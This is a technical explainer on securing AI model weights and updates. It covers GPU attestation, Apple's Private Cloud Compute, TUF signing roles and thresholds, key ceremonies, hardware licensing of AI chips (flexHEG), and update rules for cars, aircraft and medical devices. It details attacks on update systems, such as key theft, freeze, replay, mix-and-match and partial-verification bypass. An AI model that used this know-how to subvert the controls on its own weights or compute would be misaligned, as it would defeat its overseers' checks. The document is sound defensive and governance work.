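Software that checks a GPU's report gets results that, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, include the VBIOS and driver versions, whether the measurements match NVIDIA's reference values, and whether the random number matches. The driver check apparently doesn't cover the kernel driver. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reports that the check still passed after they loaded a modified kernel driver. This is one person's observation, but it fits the design, since the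 kernel driver runs on the CPU and the GPU has no obvious way to measure it. A system builder should make sure that the CPU's measurements cover the driver.

The GPU's report doesn't measure the weights, which reach the GPU as data after it has started, just as they reach the CPU. Cohere, a model developer that sells a confidential hosting service, lists the measurements in its combined CPU and GPU evidence as the firmware, kernel, inference workload and container policy, plus the GPU's firmware and driver. A customer who checked all of these would know which program ran the model but need separate evidence about the weights.

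Hashing the weights on the GPU would bring the check closer to where the model runs. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes software built at Intel Labs that does this on existing hardware. That hardware can't yet attest the result. For attestation, the design depends on TDX Connect, an Intel technology that extends a confidential virtual machine's protection to attached devices. Until hardware that supports it is available, a server can use dm-verity or a measured loader to tie the weights to its attestation.

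### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to answer Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone. In the original design, each server, or node, uses Apple's own chips and a reduced version of its operating systems. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from the security company Sentry, describes how a node starts. Apple packages the operating system and services as cryptexes, which are signed bundles of code and data. A program called darwin-init fetches the node's configuration, downloads and installs the cryptexes, then restarts everything above the kernel. If any cryptex fails to install, the node's services don't start.

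Sentry also found a flaw in this step that weakened PCC's guarantees. SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27*, a secondary source, reports that the affected configuration files were outside the attestation and that Apple has since fixed the flaw. A similar system should measure its settings as well as its code, as Tinfoil does by putting the hash of its configuration on the command line.

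A Private Cloud Compute node can run only the code in its trust cache, a signed list of permitted code. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple approves the list for the specific node, and that the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in Apple's chips, loads it so that nobody can add to it while the node runs. Apple also left out remote shells and debugging tools. The Signed System Volume, which Apple also uses for a Mac's system files, protects the integrity of both models and code. It commits to the files with a tree of hashes, and the kernel rejects content that doesn't match, roughly as dm-verity does on Linux.

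For each release of Private Cloud Compute, Apple puts the measurements of the code in an append-only public log, so it can't remove an entry undetected. It publishes the software images within 90 days, or sooner if a relevant update comes out. A release could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders can examine it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log's consistency, downloading a release and running it in a virtual machine on a Mac with at least 16 gigabytes of memory.

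The user's device does the final check. Before a phone sends a request, Apple's load balancer offers it a small set of nodes. The phone verifies their certificates and compares their attested measurements with the releases in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only the nodes that pass can read it. If an Apple employee installed unlisted software on a node, that node couldn't decrypt any requests. Apple describes the log as a record of code, so the phone's assurance about the weights seems to depend on that code rejecting model files that Apple hasn't approved.

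A phone also needs evidence that a node's keys are in genuine hardware. Apple takes high-resolution images of each node's components before sealing it, then inspects the node again at the data centre with an outside observer present. Apple then issues the certificate that phones will check. In an assurance report (Apple, 2026), the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's claim that its provisioning controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026.

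In that design Apple makes the hardware, issues the certificates and runs the service. *OpenPcc* (2026) objects that a compromise at Apple would leave users with no independent party to verify the nodes. Its alternative uses Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, so the chip makers vouch for a machine that another company operates. In tests with a language model of 8 billion parameters, the overhead per request was a single-digit percentage of the GPU's computing time. The design keeps this overhead low by caching attestation results, so an operator must balance speed against how recent the evidence is.

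Apple has since added outside roots of trust to part of its service. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, describes extending the service to Google's data centres, using Intel CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Where a compromised component could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two roots from independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only record of the hardware. It treats the host's software as something users must trust, so it will publish that software for inspection too. At the announcement, Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview. Apple's devices still accept only PCC software that Apple has approved.

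Tinfoil's system is easier for an outsider to check in two respects. Its disk image is reproducible, so anyone can rebuild it from the published inputs and get the same bytes, whereas Apple publishes all of its production binaries but only part of the source code. The root hash in Tinfoil's public configuration also identifies the exact weights. But Tinfoil's client software takes the expected measurements from the company's signed releases, so a malicious release that got through the build process could pass the client's checks, although the public log would keep a record of it.

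## Dividing signing authority among keys and people

If a loader checks weights with a single public key, a thief who copies the matching private key can sign weights that every server will load. If the owner loses the private key, nobody can sign a correction, and the servers keep running their current weights, even if those weights are flawed. The owner then has to install a new public key on every machine by a method that doesn't depend on the lost key.

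Two break-ins in August 2008 came close to the first of these outcomes. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes how an intruder got into the server that signed software for Fedora, a version of Linux. The server held the signing key, encrypted with a passphrase that staff typed in whenever they signed something, so an intruder who recorded their keystrokes could have obtained the key. Fedora issued a new key but delivered it in a package signed with the old one, so a thief with the old key could have sent out a replacement in the same way.

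Red Hat, another Linux distributor, kept its key in custom hardware and believes the key never left it. An intruder still signed several malicious versions of OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines. Red Hat then had no secure way to make its customers' computers reject those packages. Samuel and colleagues therefore treat the ability to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to having the key.

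At both companies, a single key was enough to authorize anything. The alternative is to use different keys to authorize different decisions, and to require several keys for the decisions that would do the most damage if misused.

### Four roles

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for dividing signing authority among keys and people. Its designers began work in 2009, drawing on the updater for the Tor anonymity network. TUF can deliver any kind of file, so developers can use it unmodified for model weights. It has four main roles, each with its own keys. Each role signs a small metadata file rather than the weights themselves.

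The root role signs a list of the keys each role may use, including its own, and the number of signatures each role needs. The targets role signs a list of the available files with their sizes and hashes, which for a model would be the manifest. The snapshot role signs a list of the targets files' current version numbers. The timestamp role signs a short statement containing the current snapshot's version number and usually its hash.

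The targets role alone would stop forgery. The other roles exist because an attacker can also do harm with files that the developer really did sign. Suppose the developer releases version 8 of a model to fix a flaw in version 7. In a freeze attack, an attacker who controls the network could answer every request with files from the day before the release, so that the server never receives version 8. The attacker could also send version 6 to a server that already has version 7, or combine version 8's weights with a content filter from version 6 that was never tested with them.

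TUF counters a freeze by using timestamps that expire quickly, which the developer's system automatically replaces at short intervals. An attacker who controls the connection can still block the update, but a server that receives only expired timestamps can raise an alarm or stop serving. Version numbers prevent the replay of old releases, as they do for firmware. The snapshot prevents the mixing of releases by specifying which versions of the lists belong together. This is important when different teams sign separate lists. If the weights and the filter are in a single targets file, that file already ties them together.

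A server looking for an update starts from the root file it already trusts, downloads any newer root files, and then downloads the timestamp, snapshot and targets files in that order. At each step it checks the signatures, version and expiry date. It downloads the weights last, stops if they exceed the listed size, and passes them to the loader only after checking that their hash matches the listed one. The size limit prevents an attacker from tying up the server with an endless download.

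The Python Package Index (PyPI), from which Python programmers download libraries, offers a worked example of lifetimes and storage rules. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013) sets out the plan for using TUF there, which the Python project later accepted.

| Role | What it signs | Expires after (PyPI) | Where PyPI keeps the key | Main attack it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Keys and signature counts for every role | One year | Offline | Use of an unauthorised or withdrawn key |
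| Targets | Hashes and sizes of files | One year | Offline | Forged or substituted files |
| Snapshot | Current version of every targets file | One day | Online | Mixing files from different releases |
| Timestamp | Version and hash of the current snapshot | One day | Online | Freezing a server on an old release |

An offline key is a key that the update servers can't reach. The Update Framework recommends keeping the snapshot key offline as well, but PyPI has to sign a new snapshot whenever somebody uploads a library, possibly every minute. PyPI's targets file can last a year because it only passes authority to other roles, which list the libraries and sign daily. A model developer's targets file would list the weights, so it should expire around when the next release is expected, as Samuel and colleagues advise. They suggest letting the root file last longer, for several years in some projects,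 partly because every use of a root key exposes it to some risk.

What an attacker who can answer a server's requests gains depends on which keys they steal. With the timestamp key, they can freeze servers until some other piece of metadata expires. Adding the snapshot key lets them mix releases. To install malicious files, they need the timestamp, snapshot and targets keys together, or enough root keys to authorize keys of their own.

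This makes the targets role look safer than it is. If the snapshot and timestamp keys are on one automated server, a single break-in exposes both. Someone who steals the targets keys may not even need to break into that server if it automatically signs a snapshot of any validly signed list uploaded to it. With this automation, the targets keys are the main barrier to forged weights, and their owner should guard them almost as closely as the root keys.

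A server that starts from a clean disk image has no record of the last version number it accepted unless it keeps that number in protected storage. Without that record, only expiry dates help protect it from replayed releases. With PyPI's lifetimes, an attacker could still give the server a release that the developer had replaced up to a day earlier. An attacker who can set the server's clock back can also make expired metadata valid again.

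TUF doesn't establish the first trusted key, so its specification requires the developer to ship a root file with the client software. On a server with measured boot, this file belongs in the measured image. Uptane, a variant for cars, has the same four roles as TUF.

### How many signatures

A TUF role can have several keys and require signatures from a minimum number of them. With a threshold of k out of n, an attacker needs k keys, while the owner can keep signing until n − k + 1 are lost. Raising the threshold for the same n therefore makes theft harder, but it also means that fewer lost keys are enough to stop the owner from signing.

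If each key has a probability p of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that an attacker obtains at least k of them is

P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i keys from n. The chance of losing too many keys comes from the same formula, with the probability of loss in place of p and n − k + 1 in place of k. For illustration, suppose that each key has a 1% chance of theft and a 5% chance of loss in a year.

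| Signatures required | Attacker obtains enough keys | Owner loses too many keys |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 9.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.73% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00000001% | 22.6% |

With a 3-of-5 threshold, an attacker needs three keys, and the owner is locked out after losing three. The chance of theft is about 1 in 100,000 and the chance of lockout about 1 in 860, both much lower than with a single key. Requiring all five keys would make theft almost impossible, but the owner would have more than a one in five chance of being locked out within the year.

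Samuel and colleagues suggest that even a small project can manage a 2-of-2 signing threshold. That protects well against theft but nearly doubles the risk of lockout compared with a single key. Adding a third key takes little extra effort and removes most of that risk, so 2 of 3 is a better minimum for a root that has to last for years.

The percentages in the table are only as reliable as the assumed 1% and 5%, and Samuel and colleagues say that nobody can clearly quantify the probability of a key's compromise. The assumption that keys are compromised independently is even weaker. If some event also had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of exposing all five keys at once, the chance of theft for 3 of 5 would rise to about 1 in 990, a hundred times the figure in the table. Adding more keys of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

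In many ordinary arrangements, a single event can affect all the keys. The five keys may be in one cloud account, or in five HSMs with the same faulty firmware. One administrator may know all the passwords, or one flawed library may have generated every key. A fire can destroy keys kept in one building, and key holders who live in one country can all receive the same court order. Samuel and colleagues recommend separate systems, different passwords and a variety of key types and key-generation software. They also warn that a small organisation with too many keys will probably end up storing them together, where they protect no better than a single key.

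An attacker can also get a malicious file signed without compromising any keys. If all five key holders read the hash they are approving from the same screen, an attacker who controls that computer can trick them all into signing the file. Each holder should obtain the manifest separately and compute its hash on a separate machine.

The simplest way to implement a threshold is to attach several ordinary signatures and have the server count them, as TUF does. Combining the holders' partial results into one signature saves space but is harder to set up. Space hardly matters here, since three ML-DSA-87 signatures take up about 14 kilobytes beside 140 gigabytes of weights. The server must count distinct keys, not signatures, or one holder could sign three times. TUF's specification therefore forbids counting more than one signature from the same key.

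### Making and guarding the root keys

The owner generates offline keys in a key ceremony, a scripted procedure meant to ensure that private keys exist only in their intended storage. Kuppusamy and colleagues describe one for PyPI. The administrators take a trusted computer with a hardware source of random numbers to a place where nobody can pick up its electrical or other emissions. They update the operating system, then disconnect the machine from every network. Scripts perform the tedious steps because people make mistakes typing long sequences of commands.

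They generate the keys in encrypted form, preferably inside an HSM that they own. A cloud provider's HSM is the next choice, followed by ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. If they have to use a disk or memory card, they destroy it afterwards. They carry data to and from the machine by hand and make two encrypted backups, one with everything needed to rebuild the system and one with only the material for the online servers. They also print the hashes of the new metadata so that they can check the files on the servers after a suspected break-in. A model developer could give the same printed hash to the people who build the server image, so that they can check the root file before fixing it in the image.

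Each holder of a root key may instead generate it outside this ceremony and sign the root file separately, so that compromising one room or computer wouldn't expose all the root keys. At PyPI, the board of the Python Software Foundation would choose the holders, and a majority of them could authorize or revoke any other key.

PyPI's administrators generate two targets keys, sign the targets file with both and then delete them. Nobody can steal a deleted key, and the file changes so rarely that they can create new keys for each version. This approach would suit a file that only assigns permanent responsibilities to teams, but not one where a developer lists new weights every week.

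An HSM would have helped Fedora more than it helped Red Hat. It stops an intruder from copying the key and using it elsewhere for years, so the forging ends once the owner removes the intruder. Until then the intruder can still use the key, because an HSM receives only a hash to sign and can't check whether it belongs to the approved weights or to altered ones. The owner should send a record of every signature to a machine that an intruder on the signing server can't reach, so that the record shows which files to reject after a break-in. An HSM can also break, so the owner needs a second one with its own key or, except with LMS, a protected copy of the first key.

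### From the training run to the server

Before a server loads new weights, three groups with different knowledge each have to make a decision. The training team knows which file came out of the run. The evaluation team knows which file it tested and how that file performed. The people who operate the service know which machines should load it and when. If one release manager signs for all three groups, one dishonest or deceived person can ship an untested model.

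Each group can instead sign its own statement. All the statements include h, the hash of the manifest, which ties them to the same exact set of files.

| Statement | Who signs | What it contains besides h |
|---|---|---|
| Training finished | An HSM at the training cluster and the leader of the run | The run's identifier and the weights it started from |
| Evaluations passed | Two of three evaluators | The version of the tests, the results and the required scores |
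| Deployment may load it | Two of three release managers | The version number, the permitted machines and an expiry date |

The server loads the files only if all three statements are properly signed, contain the hash h that the server computes itself, and describe a permitted version and machine. This prevents anyone from getting approval for one file and shipping another. It also catches honest mistakes. For example, engineers often compress weights after testing to make the model run faster, which changes the hash. The evaluators would have to test the compressed file before the server would accept it.

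If trainers, evaluators and release managers must all approve a model release, the signing rule needs to require a minimum number of signatures from each group. *Principles for secure software distribution*, from the software-security company Chainguard, suggests rules in which signers have distinct roles. TUF's delegation feature doesn't enforce a minimum from each group. The targets role can authorise another role to sign for some of its files, but Samuel and colleagues point out that either role can then vouch for a file without the other. A single threshold across all the keys doesn't enforce it either. If each group holds two keys and the server requires any three of the six, two trainers and one evaluator could release a model without a release manager.

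A developer can fit this into TUF by making the deployment statement the targets file and listing the other two statements in it. TUF delivers them but doesn't interpret them, so somebody has to write the extra check. If the release managers' software runs this check before they sign, the servers stay simple, but anyone with enough targets keys can skip it. Running it in the loader on each server is safer and adds little code, because the loader already verifies signatures.

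Delegation is useful for limiting what a team can sign. A developer could authorise the team that works for one hospital to sign only files in the folder for that hospital's adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour for a particular task. TUF requires the server to check that the file's path falls within the limits at every level of delegation, so a thief with that team's key couldn't replace the main model or another customer's adapter.

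When an urgent fix leaves no time for full evaluation, a separate emergency rule would be better than one master key, which would bring back the single point of failure. The rule might require signatures from four of five senior staff and make the release expire after two days. None of these groups should hold the root keys alone, because whoever controls the root can appoint new trainers, evaluators and release managers.

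### Who should hold the root

An AI server has at least two sets of root keys, one for firmware and one for weights. The firmware keys are more powerful, because whoever holds them can replace the loader that contains the weights key.

Chip makers usually hold the firmware keys already, and they can argue that they should hold the rest too, because they control the factory where the first key is installed and can repair a flaw in every machine at once, whichever company's model it runs. Some researchers would use this position to control who may run AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence in the form of a cryptographic key that unlocks a chip for a set amount of work, such as a number of operations. The chip then shuts down or slows down until the operator obtains another licence.

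Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, proposes delivering such licensing in a firmware update. He estimates that existing chips could support it within a year if they can verify firmware, reject old versions and store data securely. Chip makers might accept it because it could let them sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues from a government's perspective that fewer smuggled chips will work if chips need periodic authorisation. It proposes licensing as a supplement to export controls and does not assume perfect security. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that voltage attacks like those Caliptra guards against could defeat the signature check on less protected chips.

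A buyer would object that the machine then works only while the licence issuer stays in business and chooses to keep issuing licences. The usual defence is that licensing should apply only in risky cases that a law or company policy covers, such as exports to places where theft is likely. That limits how many buyers face the problem, but those who do would still need a contract or a technical fallback that keeps the machine working if the issuer disappears.

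A model developer can make a stronger claim to the weights keys. It made the files, knows which are genuine and will get the blame for a substitute. It can also withdraw a flawed release faster than any outside body. But customers risk lock-in, because a loader with only one developer's key can't run a competitor's model, or even the customer's own modified version of the same model. The developer has good reason to reserve its key for its own models, since its signature is a guarantee only if nobody else can add files under its name, but this doesn't justify stopping the owner from installing another key beside it.

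Owners would argue for control over updates because they paid for the machine, answer for what it does and have to keep it running after the suppliers stop supporting it. A hospital might want to stay on an older model that its doctors have tested, whatever the developer recommends. Caliptra gives owners some of this control over firmware by requiring their signatures. But an owner with sole control can also remove a safeguard, and a government worried about stolen or smuggled chips may see the owner as the adversary.

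Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a way for owners of AI chips to restrict how they use them. Their design, flexHEG, seals a chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the data passing in and out. The owner could commit the chip for a fixed period to a rule that even the owner couldn't remove, and others could verify the commitment. For example, an owner might promise to run a powerful model only with certain safeguards in place.

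The design also allows several parties to hold authority together, and a public body could be one of them. Petrie and Aarne specify that a chip should accept a change to its rules only if enough designated parties have approved it, and that different kinds of change could require approval from different parties. For international agreements, Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring signatures from several key states or a large majority of participating states. No government could then change the rules alone, and a smaller country could rely on a powerful one's promise because the hardware would enforce it. The rules could, for example, prevent a model from leaving a group of approved chips.

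This is threshold signing with governments as the key holders, and it has the same trade-off. If four of five states have to sign, any two can block a change, which protects a minority from rules it rejects. But the proposal also allows a requirement that chips stop working unless they install an update at regular intervals, such as every three months. Two states could then shut down every chip within three months by refusing to sign anything.

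Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computation could be badly abused. Their main safeguard is to require approval from several major states, so that no single government can use the rules for its own political ends. They would also keep the mechanism that responds to tampering separate from the updatable processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. When its rules expire, a chip could fall back to a simple, restrictive set instead of stopping. A blocked update would then slow work rather than halt it, provided the basic rules left enough room for ordinary work.

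The original idea for flexHEG would also have limited what later updates could do, for example by forbidding any rule that makes a chip report to the authorities. The 2025 report concludes that this is probably not feasible in early versions. Designers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely in a formal language, then enforce the definitions with firmware that nobody can correct afterwards. The parties who set the rules also might not agree to restrict themselves.

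Some states would also see binding rules from abroad as a violation of their sovereignty. Petrie and colleagues therefore think that early versions should probably have no mechanism for forced updates. Owners would prove what their chips had done, and might make voluntary commitments, but no outsider could impose a rule through the hardware. Petrie and colleagues argue that this gives states no coercive power they don't already have. A government could still order owners to hand over the proof, so owners would have to rely on domestic law for protection.

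All of this is some way off. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEG conceptual and recommends working on licensing in parallel. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected chips in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. They think parts added to existing machines could arrive sooner, but with weaker security.

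For a commercial server today, it is probably best to give each party the decisions it is competent to make. The chip maker and the owner sign firmware together. The developer signs its own models under a threshold scheme. The owner chooses which developers' keys the loader contains and can replace them. A regulator that needs to know what is running can receive attestation reports without holding a signing key. Giving the regulator a signing key is worth the added risk only if some rule has to hold against the owner's wishes. In that case, the regulator should have to sign changes to that rule but not each release of the weights.

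## How cars, aircraft and medical devices authenticate updates

Cars, aircraft and medical devices receive new software for years after their owners buy them, and a bad update can injure people. Regulators in all three fields therefore have rules about who may change the software and what must happen before a change takes effect. Carmakers have the most detailed public design. It addresses how an automated server can choose the right update for each machine without being able to forge one, a problem that AI services share.

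### Uptane's two repositories

A car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units (ECUs), which run parts such as the brakes, door locks and engine. They come from different suppliers, and some are very limited. *Uptane*, the 2016 paper by Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues that proposed the design, gives 20 kilobits a second as the top speed of one common network inside cars. At that speed, a one-megabyte file takes nearly seven minutes to reach its ECU.

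A carmaker wants to choose software for each vehicle as soon as it requests an update, because two cars of the same model may have different parts or paid features. That requires a signing key on an online server, where an intruder could use it. Keeping the key offline would be safer, but people would then have to sign instructions for every car by hand. Uptane, now an open standard, solves this with two repositories, each with its own set of the four TUF roles (root, targets, snapshot and timestamp).

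The Image repository lists the genuine software images. People sign these lists with offline keys and, according to Uptane's deployment guide, update the lists every two weeks or monthly. Each entry contains an image's filename, size and hash. It should also name the hardware models that can use the image and include a release counter that goes up with every new version. The carmaker can let a brake supplier sign for the supplier's own ECUs only.

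The Director repository selects the images each vehicle should install. When a car checks for updates, its main computer, the Primary, sends the Director a signed report of the software on every ECU. The Director checks the report against a database of the car's parts and works out which images the car needs and whether they are compatible. It then signs a list for that car alone, pairing each ECU's serial number with a filename and a hash. It signs automatically with online keys, so only its root keys stay offline. The deployment guide suggests a single key for each online role, because an intruder on the server could use any number of keys stored there.

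The Primary must perform what Uptane calls full verification. It gets the current time from a secure source, then checks the Director's four metadata files as any TUF client does. If they list anything new, it checks the Image repository's files in the same way. For each image on the Director's list, it finds the Image repository's entry with the same filename. The size and hash must match, and so must the hardware model and release counter if the carmaker uses them. The Primary downloads and hashes the image only after these checks pass. It then sends the image and metadata to the ECU that needs them, called a Secondary, which checks them again before installing the image.

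Many ECUs have no reliable clock, so they can't tell on their own whether a file has expired. The deployment guide recommends using a time server. Each ECU puts a fresh token in its report, and the server signs the current time together with the tokens. The tokens prevent an attacker from replaying an old signed time, as the random number prevents replay in attestation.

### What an attacker gains from each repository

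Suppose a brake controller is running release 16 and an attacker has stolen the Director's online keys. The attacker can't make a fully verifying controller install a forged image, because the Image repository doesn't list it. The controller also rejects release 12, whose counter is too low, and engine software, which is for different hardware. But the attacker can withhold release 17. They can also order the car to install genuine images that don't work together, such as new brake software with an old version of the stability control software that relies on it. Uptane calls this a mix-and-match attack, and it could make the car fail.

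An attacker who has the Image repository's keys instead can list a forged brake image there. The Director's list still contains the genuine hash, so the Primary finds a mismatch and refuses the update. Yet the deployment guide treats the theft of these keys as much more serious than a break-in at the Director, and warns that attackers could tamper with images undetected. One likely reason is that the Director's software may copy the hashes of new images from the Image repository, in which case it will soon sign the forged image's hash too. A carmaker that wants two independent checks has to give the Director its hashes by another route.

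An attacker who controls both repositories, including the offline keys that sign images, can install anything on any car. If they have a supplier's key rather than the carmaker's, they can forge software only for that supplier's ECUs.

Weaker Secondaries have less protection because Uptane lets them perform partial verification, in which they check the Director's signature on its list and the image's hash but don't check the Image repository. An attacker who has the Director's targets key and can send messages on the car's internal network can therefore bypass the Primary and install any software on these ECUs. They also don't process root metadata, so they can't securely detect that a key is no longer valid. The deployment guide recommends calling the cars in to dealers after a break-in at the Director.

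In *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* (2024), Lorch, Larraz and colleagues tested the design with software that searches a mathematical model for attacks. They combined eight security properties with nine sets of assumptions about the attacker, including one with no attacker. The search finished in 69 of the 72 cases and proved 14 free of attacks. It found five known attacks and six new vulnerabilities that could let an attacker block updates or make a car install the wrong ones. Uptane's standards body acknowledged the findings and suggested changes to its documents. Lorch and colleagues concentrated on ECUs that do only the minimum partial verification, so their results are weaker evidence against full verification.

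An attack can also do damage without getting past a signature check. Kuppusamy and colleagues point out that an ECU with room for only one image has to overwrite its working software to receive the next. If an attacker on the car's network sent random data during the transfer, the ECU would detect that the data was wrong but would have no working software left to run. They recommend enough extra storage for a second image, or at least for the parts that changed.

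An AI developer could keep its evaluators' and release managers' keys offline and give an online scheduler a separate key for signing instructions that tell each server which approved model to load. An intruder in the scheduler could then make a server load the wrong approved model, but not an unapproved one. The offline signers should also list which base models, adapters and content filters may run together. This would improve on Uptane, which leaves that decision to the Director, so anyone who steals the Director's keys can mix incompatible images. Uptane's partial verification isn't worth copying, because any server that can run a large language model can easily check a few more signatures.

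### UN Regulation 156

Uptane is voluntary, but many countries legally require compliance with the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156*, which took effect on 22 January 2021. It applies to cars, goods vehicles, trailers and agricultural machinery that allow software updates, according to the text reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*. The regulation doesn't prescribe Uptane or any other signing scheme.

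Authorities approve a vehicle design, or type, before the manufacturer can sell it. According to Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis, the regulation is meant to ensure that a vehicle's software still complies with that approval after an update. The software company itemis describes two assessments. In one, the manufacturer shows that it has a process for identifying the vehicles an update is for, checking compatibility, delivering the update securely and keeping records. In the other, it shows that each vehicle type meets the technical requirements. The manufacturer must also assess whether each update affects anything the authorities approved.

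According to Intecs Solutions' (2021) summary of the rules for over-the-air updates, a vehicle must protect updates against forgery and alteration and run them only when it has enough power. If an update fails or stops midway, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software version or enter a safe state. It must also protect its software identification numbers and let an inspector read them. One of these numbers, the RXSWIN, identifies the software behind a function that a UN regulation covers. An inspector can use it to determine the approval status of that function and its electronic control units, according to the testing company UL Solutions.

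The UN R156 rules on vehicle software updates are still changing. A 2025 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) would require manufacturers' certificates to state which series of amendments they meet, because the new 01 series may require changes to update processes. France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed more amendments in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156*. The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, names ISO 24089 as the closest technical standard.

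An AI service could use an identifier like the RXSWIN. An auditor can't tell from a version number alone whether anybody assessed that version. The developer could give each assessed combination of weights, safety filters and settings its own identifier, and the server could include that identifier in its attestation report. The auditor could then look up what the evaluators had tested.

### Software as an aircraft part

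Aviation authorities treat aircraft software much as they treat a pump or a valve. It has a part number, an approved design and a list of aircraft that may carry it, and an airline's mechanics install it. Boeing calls such software packages loadable software airplane parts. They usually follow the format in ARINC 665, an airline industry standard. Each package has a header file that lists its part number, the hardware it fits and the files it contains, with a check value for each file.

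The basic check value is a cyclic redundancy check, a short number that reveals accidental damage such as a bad disk sector. It doesn't stop a forger, who can alter the file and compute a new value. That weakness mattered less when airlines received software on disks from a known supplier. The industry added digital signatures as airlines moved to downloads. ARINC 835 covers the signing of loadable parts, and ARINC 827 defines an electronic "crate" for shipping them between companies.

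A software part may pass through a supplier, the aircraft maker and the airline before it reaches an aircraft. Each of them can sign it, so each needs a certificate that the others will accept. ATA Spec 42, an industry specification, sets common rules for how authorities check a company's identity before issuing a certificate and how the holder must protect the private key, so an airline doesn't have to agree on separate rules with every supplier. ARINC 842 gives guidance on using the certificates.

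The airline's engineers verify the manufacturer's signature on a software part, store the part in a library, and decide which aircraft should have it and when. The airline can add its own signature, and aircraft set up to check this signature accept only parts the airline has released. A mechanic loads the part on the ground, and the receiving computer checks that the part fits its hardware and arrived intact. The mechanic compares the part number the computer reports with the number on the work order, then signs the maintenance record. If the load fails, the mechanic repeats it or restores the old part. The aircraft can't depart with the affected system out of service unless its approved list of permissible faults allows it.

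The main aircraft security standard is DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe). Under it, an aircraft maker identifies ways that deliberate interference could make a flight unsafe, assesses the risks and shows the regulator that its protections work. DO-356A describes methods for doing this, and DO-355A covers security after delivery, including how airlines handle software, keys and ground equipment. The European regulator, EASA, has included cybersecurity in its general certification rules since 2021 and recognises these standards as a way to comply. The US Federal Aviation Administration has long set special security conditions for individual aircraft models, and in August 2024 it proposed general rules. It also expects airlines that fly highly connected aircraft to have an approved network security programme.

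A designer of AI updates can require the operator's signature, as with the airline's signature on aircraft updates. For example, a hospital that runs a model on its own equipment could hold a release key, and its servers would load new weights only if both the developer and the hospital had signed them. Caliptra similarly requires both the vendor and the owner to sign firmware. An urgent safety fix would have to wait until someone at the hospital approved it, so the developer and the hospital should agree on an approval deadline in advance.

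### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer must normally ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This works badly for AI models, which manufacturers improve by repeated retraining. In December 2022, Congress therefore added section 515C to the main law on medical devices, which lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

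FDA's current guidance for devices that use AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which National Law Review dates to 18 August 2025. The 2024 edition divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications specifies the planned changes and how the device should perform afterwards. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update, with pass marks fixed in advance. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

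The plan for a hypothetical program that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new hospitals, provided that it still detects at least 92% of cases and raises false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy patients. The manufacturer could immediately release a retrained version that detected 93% of cases and raised false alarms on 8% of healthy patients, but not one that detected only 91% of cases or one that also looked for tumours, however accurate. FDA recommends testing on data that the developers kept separate from training, generally from different sites.

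One of the first devices with such a plan was Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. FDA authorised it in February 2020, before section 515C existed.

Many manufacturers get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change plan, the law requires them to compare the new device with the version that FDA reviewed, without any changes later made under the plan. Otherwise, each device could be slightly worse than the last and still pass, and the small differences could add up. An AI developer that tests each release only against the previous one has the same problem, and should also test against a fixed version that it has evaluated thoroughly.

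Protecting an update on its way to the device falls under section 524B of the same law, not under FDA's approval of a plan. Section 524B requires makers of connected devices to have processes that keep the devices secure and to provide patches. In its separate cybersecurity guidance, FDA expects a device to refuse software that lacks valid cryptographic authentication, and to authenticate version numbers so that an attacker can't install an older release.

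Under these two sets of rules, a device can confirm that the manufacturer signed a new model, but not that the model is within the approved plan. A designer could mostly solve this by having the evaluators add the plan's identifier to their signed statement of test results, and having the device reject any release whose scores were too low. This check would still depend on the evaluators having run the tests honestly.

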